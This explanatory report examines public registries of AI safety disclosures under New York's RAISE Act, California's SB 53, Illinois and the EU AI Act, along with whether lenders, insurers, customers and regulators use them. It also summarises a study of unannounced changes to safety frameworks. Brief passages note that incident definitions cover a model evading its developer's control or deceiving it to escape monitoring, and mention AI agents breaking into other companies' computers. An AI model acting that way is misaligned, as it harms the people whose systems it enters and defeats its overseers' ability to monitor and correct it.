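# Public registries of AI safety disclosures and whether lenders, insurers, customers and regulators use them

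## What a public registry of AI safety disclosures is, and what it means to use one

A public registry of AI safety disclosures is a collection of documents that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) must by law file with a public body and that anyone can search. Governments have long kept registries for medicines, chemicals, food factories and companies, but registries for the most capable AI models are new. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and nobody has yet observed a lender, insurer, customer or regulator using such a registry.

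These developers train foundation models, which are AI models that learn from a broad body of data and can do many different tasks, like those behind ChatGPT. The new US state laws treat a foundation model as a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A single chip performing a quadrillion operations every second would need about 3,000 years to do that many. The laws place the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, whose corporate group also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A news report, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have to register.

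A safety disclosure is whatever such a company must tell outsiders about the dangers of its models and how it handles them. These disclosures mainly concern catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These kinds include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon and a model evading its developer's control. A large frontier developer publishes a frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and manages these risks. When it releases a new model, it also publishes a transparency report, often inside a longer document called a system card.

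### Registry, website, confidential filing

Laws get this information out of developers by three routes, and the choice of route settles who can use it.

A disclosure registry puts the filings in one public place. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a registry as a centralized database that collects and manages information about products, services or companies, usually in a standard format. Anyone can also search a disclosure registry, as American consumers can already search a public database to check whether the government has approved a drug.

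A website publication duty requires the developer to post the document on its own site. California's frontier AI law does this for frameworks, according to the copy of the bill hosted by the law firm Sidley. The information is public, but no public body holds a central copy. A reader has to know which companies are covered, find the right page on each site and compare documents that have no common layout. Anyone who wants last year's version needs to have saved it. New York requires a developer to publish a justification within thirty days of a material change to its framework, which helps, but the section that requires this doesn't create an archive of earlier versions.

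A confidential filing is information that the law requires to be sent to a public body and withheld from everyone else. In New York, reports of critical safety incidents and developers' summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models are confidential filings, exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The state laws define critical safety incidents narrowly, as events such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury.

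New York's statute contains all three. The part that can be called a registry is limited to a published list of the large developers that have filed a disclosure statement, which is a form about identity and ownership. The safety documents are published on the companies' own websites instead.

McKernon and colleagues want a registry that holds far more than New York's, including training data, security measures and test results, but keeps nearly all of it confidential at first. They worry that capability test results could show malicious readers what a model can help them do, that the location of computing hardware could invite sabotage, and that technical details could help rivals race. They add that a private registry would be quicker to set up and would meet less resistance from developers. The public could only search to check whether a given model is registered.

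These are reasonable grounds for withholding a good deal, but they leave a lender or insurer with only a yes or a no. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending safety information to a similar audience of government, independent experts and other developers that contribute information of their own. Its recipients do not include lenders, insurers or customers. Much of the early thinking about AI disclosure was about what governments need to know, so the resulting documents may suit other readers badly.

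### Four users and their decisions

Here, using a disclosure means taking it into account when making a decision, so downloading a framework out of curiosity does not count.

A lender deciding whether to lend to a developer, and on what terms, is concerned with repayment rather than public safety. New York's RAISE Act caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just over the $500 million threshold. A lender can ignore a penalty that small, but not a halt to the business. The act forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, so a missing statement might worry a lender more than a weak paragraph in a framework. This is uncertain, because the act's specific sanction for a missing statement is $1,000 a day, and a state spokesperson declined to tell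 reporters how enforcement would work, according to The Paypers.

An insurer decides whether to cover a developer, or a business that depends on the developer's model, and sets the premium, the exclusions and the maximum payout. To make these decisions, it wants to know how often things go wrong and how much they cost. In the New York scheme, the closest thing to a claims history is the file of incident reports, which insurers cannot see.

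Customers decide whether to buy, from which developer and on what contract terms. A hospital or bank building a service on someone else's model may care less about biological weapons than about routine details in a transparency report, such as the model's intended uses and restrictions.

A regulator with limited staff must decide whom to investigate. It can read the confidential filings, and the benefit it seeks is avoided harm, which is hard to value in dollars. New York's office may also share reports with other government bodies, and Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states.

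### From filing to effect

A filing has to get through six steps before it changes anything.

1. **Filed.** The developer submits the document, and the document contains what the law requires.
2. **Found.** Somebody with a decision to make learns that the filing exists and gets hold of it in time.
3. **Read.** That person gets through the part that matters.
4. **Understood.** The reader can tell what it means, including whether a risk threshold at one company corresponds to anything at another.
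5. **Acted on.** The lender changes the rate, the insurer adds an exclusion, the customer goes elsewhere or the regulator opens a case.
6. **Answered.** The developer changes its conduct in response.

Losses can add up even when no single step looks especially bad. If four in five filings made it through each of the six steps (an invented figure), only about a quarter would reach the end (0.8⁶ ≈ 26%).

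Each step leaves different evidence, and researchers can misread all of it. To check filing, they can compare the companies that filed with the companies that should have, but the second list is hard to compile because outsiders can only estimate a developer's training compute. A company just over the threshold that doesn't file may look the same to them as a company just under it.

Access logs, the records a website keeps of visits and downloads, can help show whether anyone found a filing. They count automated programs along with people unless somebody filters them out, and they rarely show why a person visited. They can also badly undercount the people a filing reaches, because the log records only one visit when an analyst downloads a filing and sends a summary to five hundred insurers.

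Surveys come closer to measuring whether people read and understand filings. A researcher can ask loan officers whether they consult a registry, or give them a filing and test what they understood. But people overstate how carefully they read things they feel they ought to read, and those who never use a registry have little reason to answer a questionnaire about it. A comprehension test doesn't rely on people's accounts of their own reading, but it only measures what they can understand when a researcher gives them the page, which doesn't happen on a normal working day.

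Changes in price or terms are the best evidence that someone acted on a disclosure. If interest rates on a developer's debt rise just after an alarming filing, and rates for similar companies do not, the filing probably contributed. But other news may have arrived the same day, or lenders may have read about the filing in a newspaper without opening the registry. If nothing changes, it could be because nobody read the filing or because everybody already knew what it said. When a developer's shares don't trade publicly and its loan contracts are private, researchers may have no price to watch.

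The developer's response appears in its later filings and conduct. The filings are much easier to observe, but a company can improve its documents without improving anything else.

A developer that expects scrutiny may also take more care before anyone has read its disclosures. Kolt and colleagues argue that a duty to report safety test results could deter developers from speeding up at the expense of safety. If they are right, a registry with few visitors might still do some good, and evidence about who reads the registry would not show it. But the deterrent seems unlikely to last once developers notice that nobody reads the disclosures.

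### When reading pays

Why would a busy lender or purchasing manager open a safety filing at all? A simple rule covers most of it. Reading pays when

*chance that reading changes the decision × gain from the change > cost of reading.*

The gain from reading a filing is how much better the reader does by changing a decision than by keeping it, not the size of the disaster the filing describes. A lender with $50 million at stake gains little if it can only raise its rate slightly, even when the filing describes a severe risk. The cost is mostly staff time, plus any expert needed to explain the technical parts.

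To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose a lender thinks there is a 2% chance that a developer's filing would change its loan decision, and that the change would save it $5 million. Reading the filing is worth 2% of $5 million, or $100,000, on average. If reading it properly costs $20,000, the lender gains $80,000 on average and should read it. Now suppose a customer faces the same 2% chance and $20,000 cost, but would save only $10,000 by switching suppliers. Reading is worth $200 to this customer, who would lose $19,800 on average by doing it.

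The customer's position is worse than that comparison suggests. The lender would break even if the filing had a 0.4% chance of changing its mind, but the customer would lose money by reading even if the filing were certain to change its mind, because reading costs twice as much as the customer could gain. Even with better content in the filing, reading would be worthwhile only if it cost less or the purchase were larger.

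The chance that a filing changes a reader's decision depends on how much new information it gives them. If it is full of general assurances, that chance is close to zero, and even the lender stops reading. Readers have to guess the chance before they open a filing, so a few empty ones can put them off useful ones that follow.

A thousand customers like the one above would together gain $200,000 from a reading that costs $20,000, but none of them will do it. An intermediary, meaning anyone who reads filings and passes on a summary, score or alert, can read once and charge each customer $50. That brings in $50,000 and leaves customers $150 better off on average. Lenders already buy something similar from credit-reporting agencies, which collect payment records and public filings on borrowers and sell reports on them.

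This arithmetic explains the demand for summaries but does not guarantee that anyone will supply them. If the first fifty customers pass their summaries on to the rest, the intermediary takes in only $2,500 and loses money. It could ask the developers to pay instead, but then it would depend on the companies it is judging. A summary also leaves out detail that a particular insurer may need.

The other way to get small customers to check the registry is to make checking easy and then compulsory. McKernon and colleagues propose a duty to consult, which would require market actors to check the registry before acting. Businesses that use a qualifying model would have to verify that its developer had registered it, or face a fine. A searchable public database with a unique identifier for each model would make this easy. If a check cost $20 (an invented figure) and had the same 2% chance of changing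 the customer's decision, the customer with an average gain of $200 would check even without the fine. But the customer would learn only that the model is registered, not whether it is safe. New York's act doesn't require buyers to consult a registry.

### The position in late 2026

New York has opened its portal for developers to register, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), an unsigned blog post from 12 November, adds that the portal requires a login and that the state's announcement did not identify any company that had registered. California's requirements have applied since January 2026, but they require developers to publish their frameworks on a website, so reading those frameworks does not count as using a registry.

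At least one organisation is likely to read the disclosures. New York has launched a research centre at Binghamton University, a public university, and The Paypers reports that the centre will help the office in charge of the RAISE Act review developers' frameworks. That would make the centre a kind of intermediary, with the state as its first client. It may not see much, because it can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

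The earliest evidence will concern the first of the six steps. Section 1428 of the act, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, requires the office to publish the list of large developers that have filed, but not to count the people who look at it.

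## What California, New York, Illinois and the EU require developers to file

California legislated first with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since 1 January 2026. New York later rewrote its own law, the RAISE Act, to resemble it. The rewrite cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster. New York also adopted California's $500 million revenue test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to another law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

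California and New York now require the same frameworks and transparency reports, so a developer can write and post one set of documents for both. The main differences are in what developers must report to the state, and when. Developers have fifteen days to report a critical safety incident in California and seventy-two hours in New York. New York also requires a disclosure statement, which California's SB 53 does not, so California has no official list of the developers its law covers. Anyone checking for missing documents there must first work out which developers should have published them.

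Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to California's, with independent audits of safety compliance added. The audit is the part most likely to interest a lender, because in California and New York the developer describes its own conduct and nobody outside the company has to confirm the description before it goes online. An auditor could find that the company skipped a step it had promised to take, but this helps outsiders only if they can see the result or at least learn that the auditor found problems.

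The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold and keeps more of the paperwork private. It presumes that a general-purpose model (roughly what the American laws call a foundation model) poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following the general-purpose AI code of practice, a set of voluntary commitments from July 2025. Developers that follow the code's safety chapter give their framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

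The EU will also have a public database of high-risk AI systems, such as products that screen job applicants or decide who can have a loan. It will be a disclosure registry in the full sense, but for products rather than frontier models. A bank shopping for credit-scoring software could look up the software there but would not find a separate safety file on the underlying model.

The table sets out the main filings in California, New York and the EU.

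| Law and document | Where it sits | Who can read it | When it is due | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: framework | Developer's website | Anyone | Since 1 January 2026; yearly review; material changes within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| California: transparency report | Developer's website | Anyone | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | $1 million per violation |
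| California: critical safety incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Officials | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| California: summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Officials | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | $1 million per violation |
| New York: disclosure statement | State AI office (DIGIT) | Anyone can see who has filed; access to ownership data is unsettled | By 1 January 2027; renewal every two years, or sooner after a material change or a transfer of the model | $1,000 a day |
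| New York: framework and transparency report | Developer's website | Anyone | From 1 January 2027, on the same timetable as California's | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| New York: critical safety incident report | State AI office | Officials | 72 hours; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New York: summary of risks from internal use | State AI office | Officials | Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, or on another agreed schedule | $1 million, then $3 million |
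| EU: notice that a model has reached the systemic-risk threshold | European Commission | Officials; the Commission must publish a list of such models | Two weeks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code: framework and model report | AI Office | Officials; the public may get summaries | Framework within five working days of its adoption; model report normally by release | As above, for breaches of the AI Act itself |
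| EU code: serious incident report | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Officials | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | As above, for breaches of the AI Act itself |
| EU: entry for a high-risk system | EU database | Anyone, except for some sensitive public uses | Before sale or use, from 2 December 2027 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The last date is later than the one in the original AI Act, which was August 2026. An amending law postponed it.

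The penalties differ far more than the required documents. For a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in revenue, New York's maximum fine for a first violation would still be $1 million, while the EU could fine it 3% of revenue, or $600 million. Only the EU fine would be likely to worry a lender. A failure in the EU filings could therefore do the most damage to a borrower's finances, but outsiders may see less of those filings than of the American ones.

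### What the published documents must contain

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to explain how the developer handles ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it treats a model's capabilities as potentially catastrophic, the protections it applies at those thresholds, its use of outside assessors, and the security of its unreleased model weights. (Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.) A developer violates the act if it fails to follow its published framework or makes a false statement about its compliance.

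This turns a company's voluntary promises into legal duties, which also gives the company a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to testing every model for four weeks breaks the law if it stops after three, but it would be very hard to show that a developer had broken a commitment to "appropriate testing". The law requires detail but doesn't say how much.

The legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures", but the duties that follow include no template, common scale of risk or minimum set of tests. Each developer defines its own thresholds. An insurer comparing two frameworks could confirm that both cover the ten subjects and still be unable to tell which company is safer.

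Transparency reports have a more fixed form. Every frontier developer, including one below the revenue threshold, must give a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under the framework, but they don't have to give readers the tests themselves.

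A developer must write a transparency report when it makes a model available for others to use. A model that stays inside the company needs no report, however capable it is. The state learns about the risks of such models from the quarterly summaries, which outsiders can't read. If a borrower uses its most powerful model only internally, a lender could read every document on the borrower's website and find no account of that model.

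Smaller developers must publish basic transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, but the clause that lets New York's attorney general seek the $1 million and $3 million penalties refers only to large frontier developers. A customer who finds no report from a small developer therefore can't assume that it will be penalized.

### Who appears on New York's list

Each developer on New York's list must also file a more detailed disclosure statement, which gives its trading names, its main address and New York offices, three contacts, and its owners. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the statement need only name owners of 50% or more, so a subsidiary of a large listed company may have to name only its parent.

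It is unclear whether the public will see the ownership data. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the current text of the section in the state's code, requires the office to publish a list of developers without the contact information, but doesn't mention the owners. This may mean publishing only names, as a list of developers normally would. But a list of names would have no contact information to remove, so the exclusion suggests the legislature expected the office to publish other parts of the statement. Even so, the section seems more likely to permit the office to publish the owners than to require it.

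Somebody could also request a disclosure statement under the state's freedom of information law, because the act's exemptions from that law don't cover these statements. The office might still refuse under the law's general protections for personal privacy and commercial secrets, and a court might have to decide.

A bank would probably gain little either way, since it can ask who owns the borrower before lending. The data would matter more to a small supplier or customer, who has less power to demand an answer.

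Even as a list of names, the register has gaps. The act doesn't require the office to show when each developer filed or whether its statement is still current. Developers must pay a share of the office's costs before they may operate a frontier model in New York, but the list doesn't have to show who has paid. It doesn't have to name any models either. A company with five models appears once, so a customer who knows only a model's name has to find out who made it.

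A missing name is even harder to interpret. The company may have broken the law, or it may be exempt because it trained its models with slightly less computing power than the threshold, earned too little in the previous calendar year, or kept its models out of New York. Because the revenue test looks at the previous year, a developer that first passes $500 million in annual revenue in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer only in 2028.

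### Redactions and confidential files

Developers can redact parts of the documents they publish. New York allows redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must say what sort of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The act doesn't require redactions to be approved beforehand or give readers a procedure for challenging them.

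The freedom of information exemption for internal-use summaries appears to cite the wrong section. It refers to reports of internal-use assessments under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A journalist could argue that the summaries are therefore open to request, but the argument would probably fail because the act also requires the office to let developers submit them confidentially and to restrict access to authorised staff.

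From January 2028 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information on the incidents it has reviewed. The act requires the office to send the report to the governor and senior legislators. *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, an account of the state's plans by the local radio station WRFA, describes the report as public. California's Office of Emergency Services has a similar duty, starting a year earlier.

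Suppose a developer learns on 10 March 2027 that it has lost control of a model and that somebody has been hurt. It must report this to New York's office by 13 March and to California's by 25 March. An insurer renewing the developer's policy in June would have no right to see either report. New York's annual report could include the incident in January 2028, nearly ten months later, without naming the developer. The insurer might then know that one incident had occurred somewhere in the industry. That could help it set a general price for this kind of cover, but the insurer couldn't charge the responsible developer more than the others.

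Many worrying events won't appear in the filings, so the annual count could be zero in a year that an insurer would regard as terrible. The definition covers actual catastrophic harm; death or injury resulting from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with model weights; and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers, as several did in 2026, doesn't automatically qualify. National Law Review points out that an ordinary malfunction or wrong answer doesn't either.

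These confidentiality rules restrict the state, so lenders and insurers may still be able to get incident reports by asking the developer. Nothing in New York's act stops a developer from sharing its own reports. A bank could require a copy of every report as a condition of its loan, and an insurer could ask for the same before agreeing to cover the developer. The act also gives the developer some reason to answer honestly, because its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is not limited to published documents. The ban exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

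This route is open mainly to those with bargaining power. A hospital buying a standard subscription is unlikely to get its own clause. The act gives no private right of action, so a lender who relies on a false statement can't sue under it, although other legal claims remain intact.

The New York office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The department could therefore hold a developer's incident report and also regulate the developer's insurer, but the act doesn't provide for sharing the report with that insurer.

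### What a bank officer could learn on 2 January 2027

In a hypothetical case, a bank officer is considering a loan to Larkfield, a privately owned developer that operates in New York. She starts reviewing the loan on 2 January 2027, the day after New York's law takes effect. Larkfield sells a model above the computing threshold and believes it earned a little over $500 million in 2026.

She tries New York's list first. It may not have been published yet, because the act sets no date for its first publication. If the list includes Larkfield, she learns that the company has filed a disclosure statement, which removes one legal obstacle to its business in the state. If Larkfield is missing, she learns little, because the test for 2027 uses revenue from 2026, which ended two days ago. A company so close to the revenue threshold may not have finished the accounts that would show whether it has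 to register.

Larkfield's own website should be more useful. If California's law applied to Larkfield during 2026, the company's framework should have been online for months. She can read which dangers Larkfield tests for, what it promises to do when a model crosses a threshold, and who inside the company is responsible. If Larkfield has released a new model since the law took effect, she should find a transparency report too. She can't see the redacted parts, and she may not be able to see last year's framework unless somebody saved a copy.

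California's Office of Emergency Services must start reporting on incidents from 1 January 2027. A first report published that day would not name any companies. Illinois would provide even less information at that point, because its law would be only a day old and auditors would have almost nothing to examine.

European sources could help a little. If Larkfield sells its model in the EU and the model appears on the Commission's list of systemic-risk models, the officer has official evidence that the model is very large. That doesn't prove that Larkfield belongs on New York's list, because the EU's computing-power threshold is a tenth of New York's. She might also find a public summary of the framework and model report that Larkfield gave the AI Office, but the code calls for summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The high-risk database will not yet have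 mandatory entries.

After a day's work she would know how Larkfield says it manages catastrophic risk, and possibly that it has registered, but not whether it has reported an incident, how risky its internal models are, or what a halt to its business would cost. None of these filings cover its cash, debts or record of paying suppliers, which are the usual basis for a loan decision.

Her best next step is to write to Larkfield, using the public documents to help her choose her questions. She could ask for its disclosure statement, proof that it has paid its share of the office's costs, and any incident reports. She could also have the loan agreement require Larkfield to keep supplying them. New York's list would not show that she had used the disclosures in this way.

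### Registration and enforcement so far

New York opened its portal on 10 November 2026, which gave developers a little over seven weeks to register. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, doesn't say that either OpenAI or Anthropic has registered. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), published on 18 November, doesn't name any registered company. The deadline was still six weeks away when the EconoTimes article appeared, so the lack of named companies doesn't suggest that developers were refusing to register.

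New York has begun hiring staff to read the filings. In September Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, formerly head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). WRFA reported that existing Department of Financial Services staff were already working on the law and that more hires would follow. On 17 November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate enforcement unit for AI safety laws, which EconoTimes reported was still hiring.

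The first confidential summaries will take longer to arrive. State guidance requires them within thirty days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review. If the first reporting quarter is January to March 2027, they will be due at the office by 30 April.

Large frontier developers share the cost of running New York's scheme, which may help the office find developers that fail to register. If, hypothetically, the scheme cost $10 million a year and the state divided this equally, five registered developers would each pay $2 million. If they pointed out a sixth that should have registered, each would pay about $1.67 million, saving roughly $330,000 a year. Rivals are also better placed than most outsiders to guess how much computing power a model needed. Members of the public can report suspected incidents to the office too, but the act requires it to review only developers'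 reports.

A company without a disclosure statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, and the act lets the office also collect the company's unpaid share of the office's costs. If the daily penalty were the only charge, a company whose share was $2 million might find it cheaper to pay $365,000 for a full year than to register. The act also bans operating without a current statement.

California has had almost a year's head start but has produced little evidence that outsiders can use. Its emergency office was not required to produce an incident report in 2026. Infobae and The Paypers both compare New York's law with California's, and neither mentions a penalty or lawsuit under SB 53. This is weak evidence that there have been none, since a short news article might omit a case and an investigation can proceed in private. If there have been no cases, developers may have complied, or nobody in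 the attorney general's office may have been checking.

Lenders also have to consider that these laws might not last. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order announcing a task force to challenge state AI laws in court when they conflict with federal policy. In September 2026 a White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. A bank could still read this year's filings, but spending heavily on a system to process them would be risky.

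### Bills that would add more filings

California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency before carrying out certain audits. The agency would publish information about enrolled auditors online and accept complaints of misconduct against them. A lender who had received an audit report could then check whether its author was on the register. The register wouldn't contain the audit reports, and enrolment alone wouldn't show that an auditor was competent. It could still help buyers look up unfamiliar firms if more states follow Illinois and require audits.

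The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require far more of developers than any of the state laws. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and provide code, training data and model weights on request. The fine for breaking these rules would be at least $1 million a day, a thousand times New York's daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement. The government would learn a great deal, but a bank or customer would benefit only if the department published its conclusions in some form, because material such as model weights is too easily stolen to put on a public website.

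In the summer of 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a bill that would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or completely shut down an AI system, according to a news release that Spangler quotes. This requirement concerns the system rather than a filing. But an insurer would care whether the shutdown controls exist and work, and would need a test result or a certificate to find out.

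### Proposals for a fuller registry

New York could move much closer to a disclosure registry without a new law. Section 1429 of the act lets the office consider further reporting and publication requirements, including requirements that developers send it their frameworks and provide information after a critical safety incident. The office could require each developer to submit the framework and transparency reports it already posts online. It could then collect them in one place, date each version and keep the old ones.

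The usual arguments for secrecy hardly apply to a state archive, because anyone can already read the redacted documents on the developers' websites. Developers would have to upload each document, but that is little work compared with writing it. The bank officer would no longer need to know where each company keeps its framework or hope that somebody had saved last year's. She would still have trouble comparing two companies, because companies define their thresholds differently.

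In 2024, McKernon and colleagues proposed a fuller, mostly confidential registry that would list models as well as companies. A buyer could then look up the exact model on offer, which New York's list doesn't allow. Their case for confidentiality is much stronger for the technical details they want to collect than it would be for frameworks.

Incident reports are the hardest filings to make public. In New York, a developer has only 72 hours to send one, so its first account may be wrong. The report may also describe a weakness that the company hasn't yet repaired. Publishing it immediately could therefore mislead lenders and help attackers. Publication could also discourage reporting. The clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe one has, so the developer is the first to judge whether an event qualifies. If regulators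 published every report, some companies would be tempted to conclude that an event fell just outside the definition, and regulators would then know less than they do under a confidential system.

Most of this concern calls for delay and careful editing rather than permanent anonymity. The office could wait until the developer had fixed the weakness, say for ninety days, and then publish the developer's name, the date and the type of harm. Those details would help an attacker very little, but they would help an insurer a good deal by letting it begin to connect incidents with particular companies. Most of the events in the definition also involve death or injury, which are hard to keep out of the news for long.

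The disagreement is about how much developers would hide if they expected to be named later. Nobody can know this before the scheme starts, and it will be difficult to measure afterwards because incidents that developers hide may never be discovered. Delayed publication still seems better for deaths and injuries, where police, hospitals and courts may expose a developer that stays silent. The case for confidential reports is much stronger when a model deceives its developer without hurting anyone, because the company may hold all the evidence.

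## What the published safety documents leave out

A lender who reads a developer's framework today needs to know whether its promises will still be there next year. Developers revise these documents often, and most publish a summary of the changes, such as a list at the back of the new version or a post on the company's site. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared these summaries with the documents and found that a reader who relied on the summaries would miss most of the important changes.

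### Changes that developers don't announce

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 versions of public frameworks from the twelve developers that have published one. Nine of these are files that a developer replaced with slightly different text under the same web address or version label. The figures on revisions cover only the seven developers that had issued two or more labelled versions.

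The study follows 710 commitments through twelve revisions. A commitment is any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, whether with "must" or only with "may". Zhu counts a change as material, rather than as new wording with the same force, if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts on it, how firmly it binds, how much the developer will disclose, or what must follow from a test result.

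For each material change, Zhu asked what somebody would learn from the developer's account alone. Zhu calls the change announced if the account reveals that the commitment changed and in which direction, and partly announced if it mentions the subject but omits the direction or substance. A change is silent if the account doesn't mention even the subject. The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

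*strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes*

*lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes*

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of what changed. Those eight contain 392 material changes, of which developers announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not mention 118. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 64% (252 of 392). The lenient rate, which counts only the changes developers did not mention, is 30% (118 of 392). When a change is partly announced, the reader learns roughly where to look but has to compare two versions to find out what changed.

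| Revision | Form of account | Length in words | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 4,710 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 14,274 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | List | 1,971 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 863 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 358 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
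| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 1,353 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | List | 291 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 2,139 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

xAI made the other four revisions, and Zhu could find no account of them published by the company. These revisions contain another 88 material changes, which the headline figures exclude. Counting those changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

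A longer explanation doesn't seem to help much. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about its version 3.0, yet two-thirds of the changes were still silent on the strict test. Google DeepMind did best, with an explanation of 358 words. The share of silent changes on that test was lower for lists than for prose (61% against 70%), but with only eight revisions the difference could easily be chance.

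A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, works much better. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, though not for the large one that produced version 3.0. Zhu checked one of the five in full and found five material changes, all of them marked. By the strict test, Anthropic's two written summaries of the same revision failed to disclose two of those changes. Readers of a redline still have to pick out the important edits themselves, because it marks a corrected date the same way as a dropped promise.

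### Which way the promises move

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share falls to 70% without the commitments that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

The 75% also excludes 173 commitments that developers added. With these included, weakenings make up only about 48% of all material changes. Neither percentage measures how much safety changed, since a new promise to publish a summary may do far less for safety than an old promise to stop training. But the 75% is more useful to a lender who relied on an existing promise, because it shows that developers loosened such promises much more often than they tightened them.

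Developers were also less open about weakening promises than about strengthening them. On the strict test, they were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient test, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers therefore mentioned the subject of a weakened promise about as often as that of a strengthened one, but they were less likely to make clear that the promise had become weaker. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide the weakenings, because the people who write these accounts may be more enthusiastic about what they have added.

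An unannounced change to a safety framework can worry an insurer but reassure a lender. Anthropic's first framework included a commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its safety procedures fell behind. As Zhu reads it, version 2.0 replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and Anthropic's account of the revision didn't mention the change. An insurer would probably see this as the loss of a safeguard. A lender might be relieved, at least in the short run, because a pause would stop the borrower from earning money on new models.

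### One change from start to finish

Google DeepMind's framework defines a level at which a model's contribution to AI research becomes a serious risk. In version 2.0, from February 2025, that level applied to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, from September 2025, it applies to a model that "has been used" in this way, with progress accelerating from "historical rates".

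Zhu matched the two passages because they govern the same threshold under slightly different names. Zhu then coded the change as a material weakening, mainly because the numbers were removed. Losing the "2x" is weak evidence by itself, since Zhu's rules generally treat anything after "e.g." as an illustration. Losing the dates is better evidence, because anyone could compare progress with 2020 to 2024 under the old wording, but "historical rates" could mean almost any period.

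The removal of "can" seems at least as important. A model that could speed up research this much, but had not yet done so, met the old definition and doesn't meet the new one.

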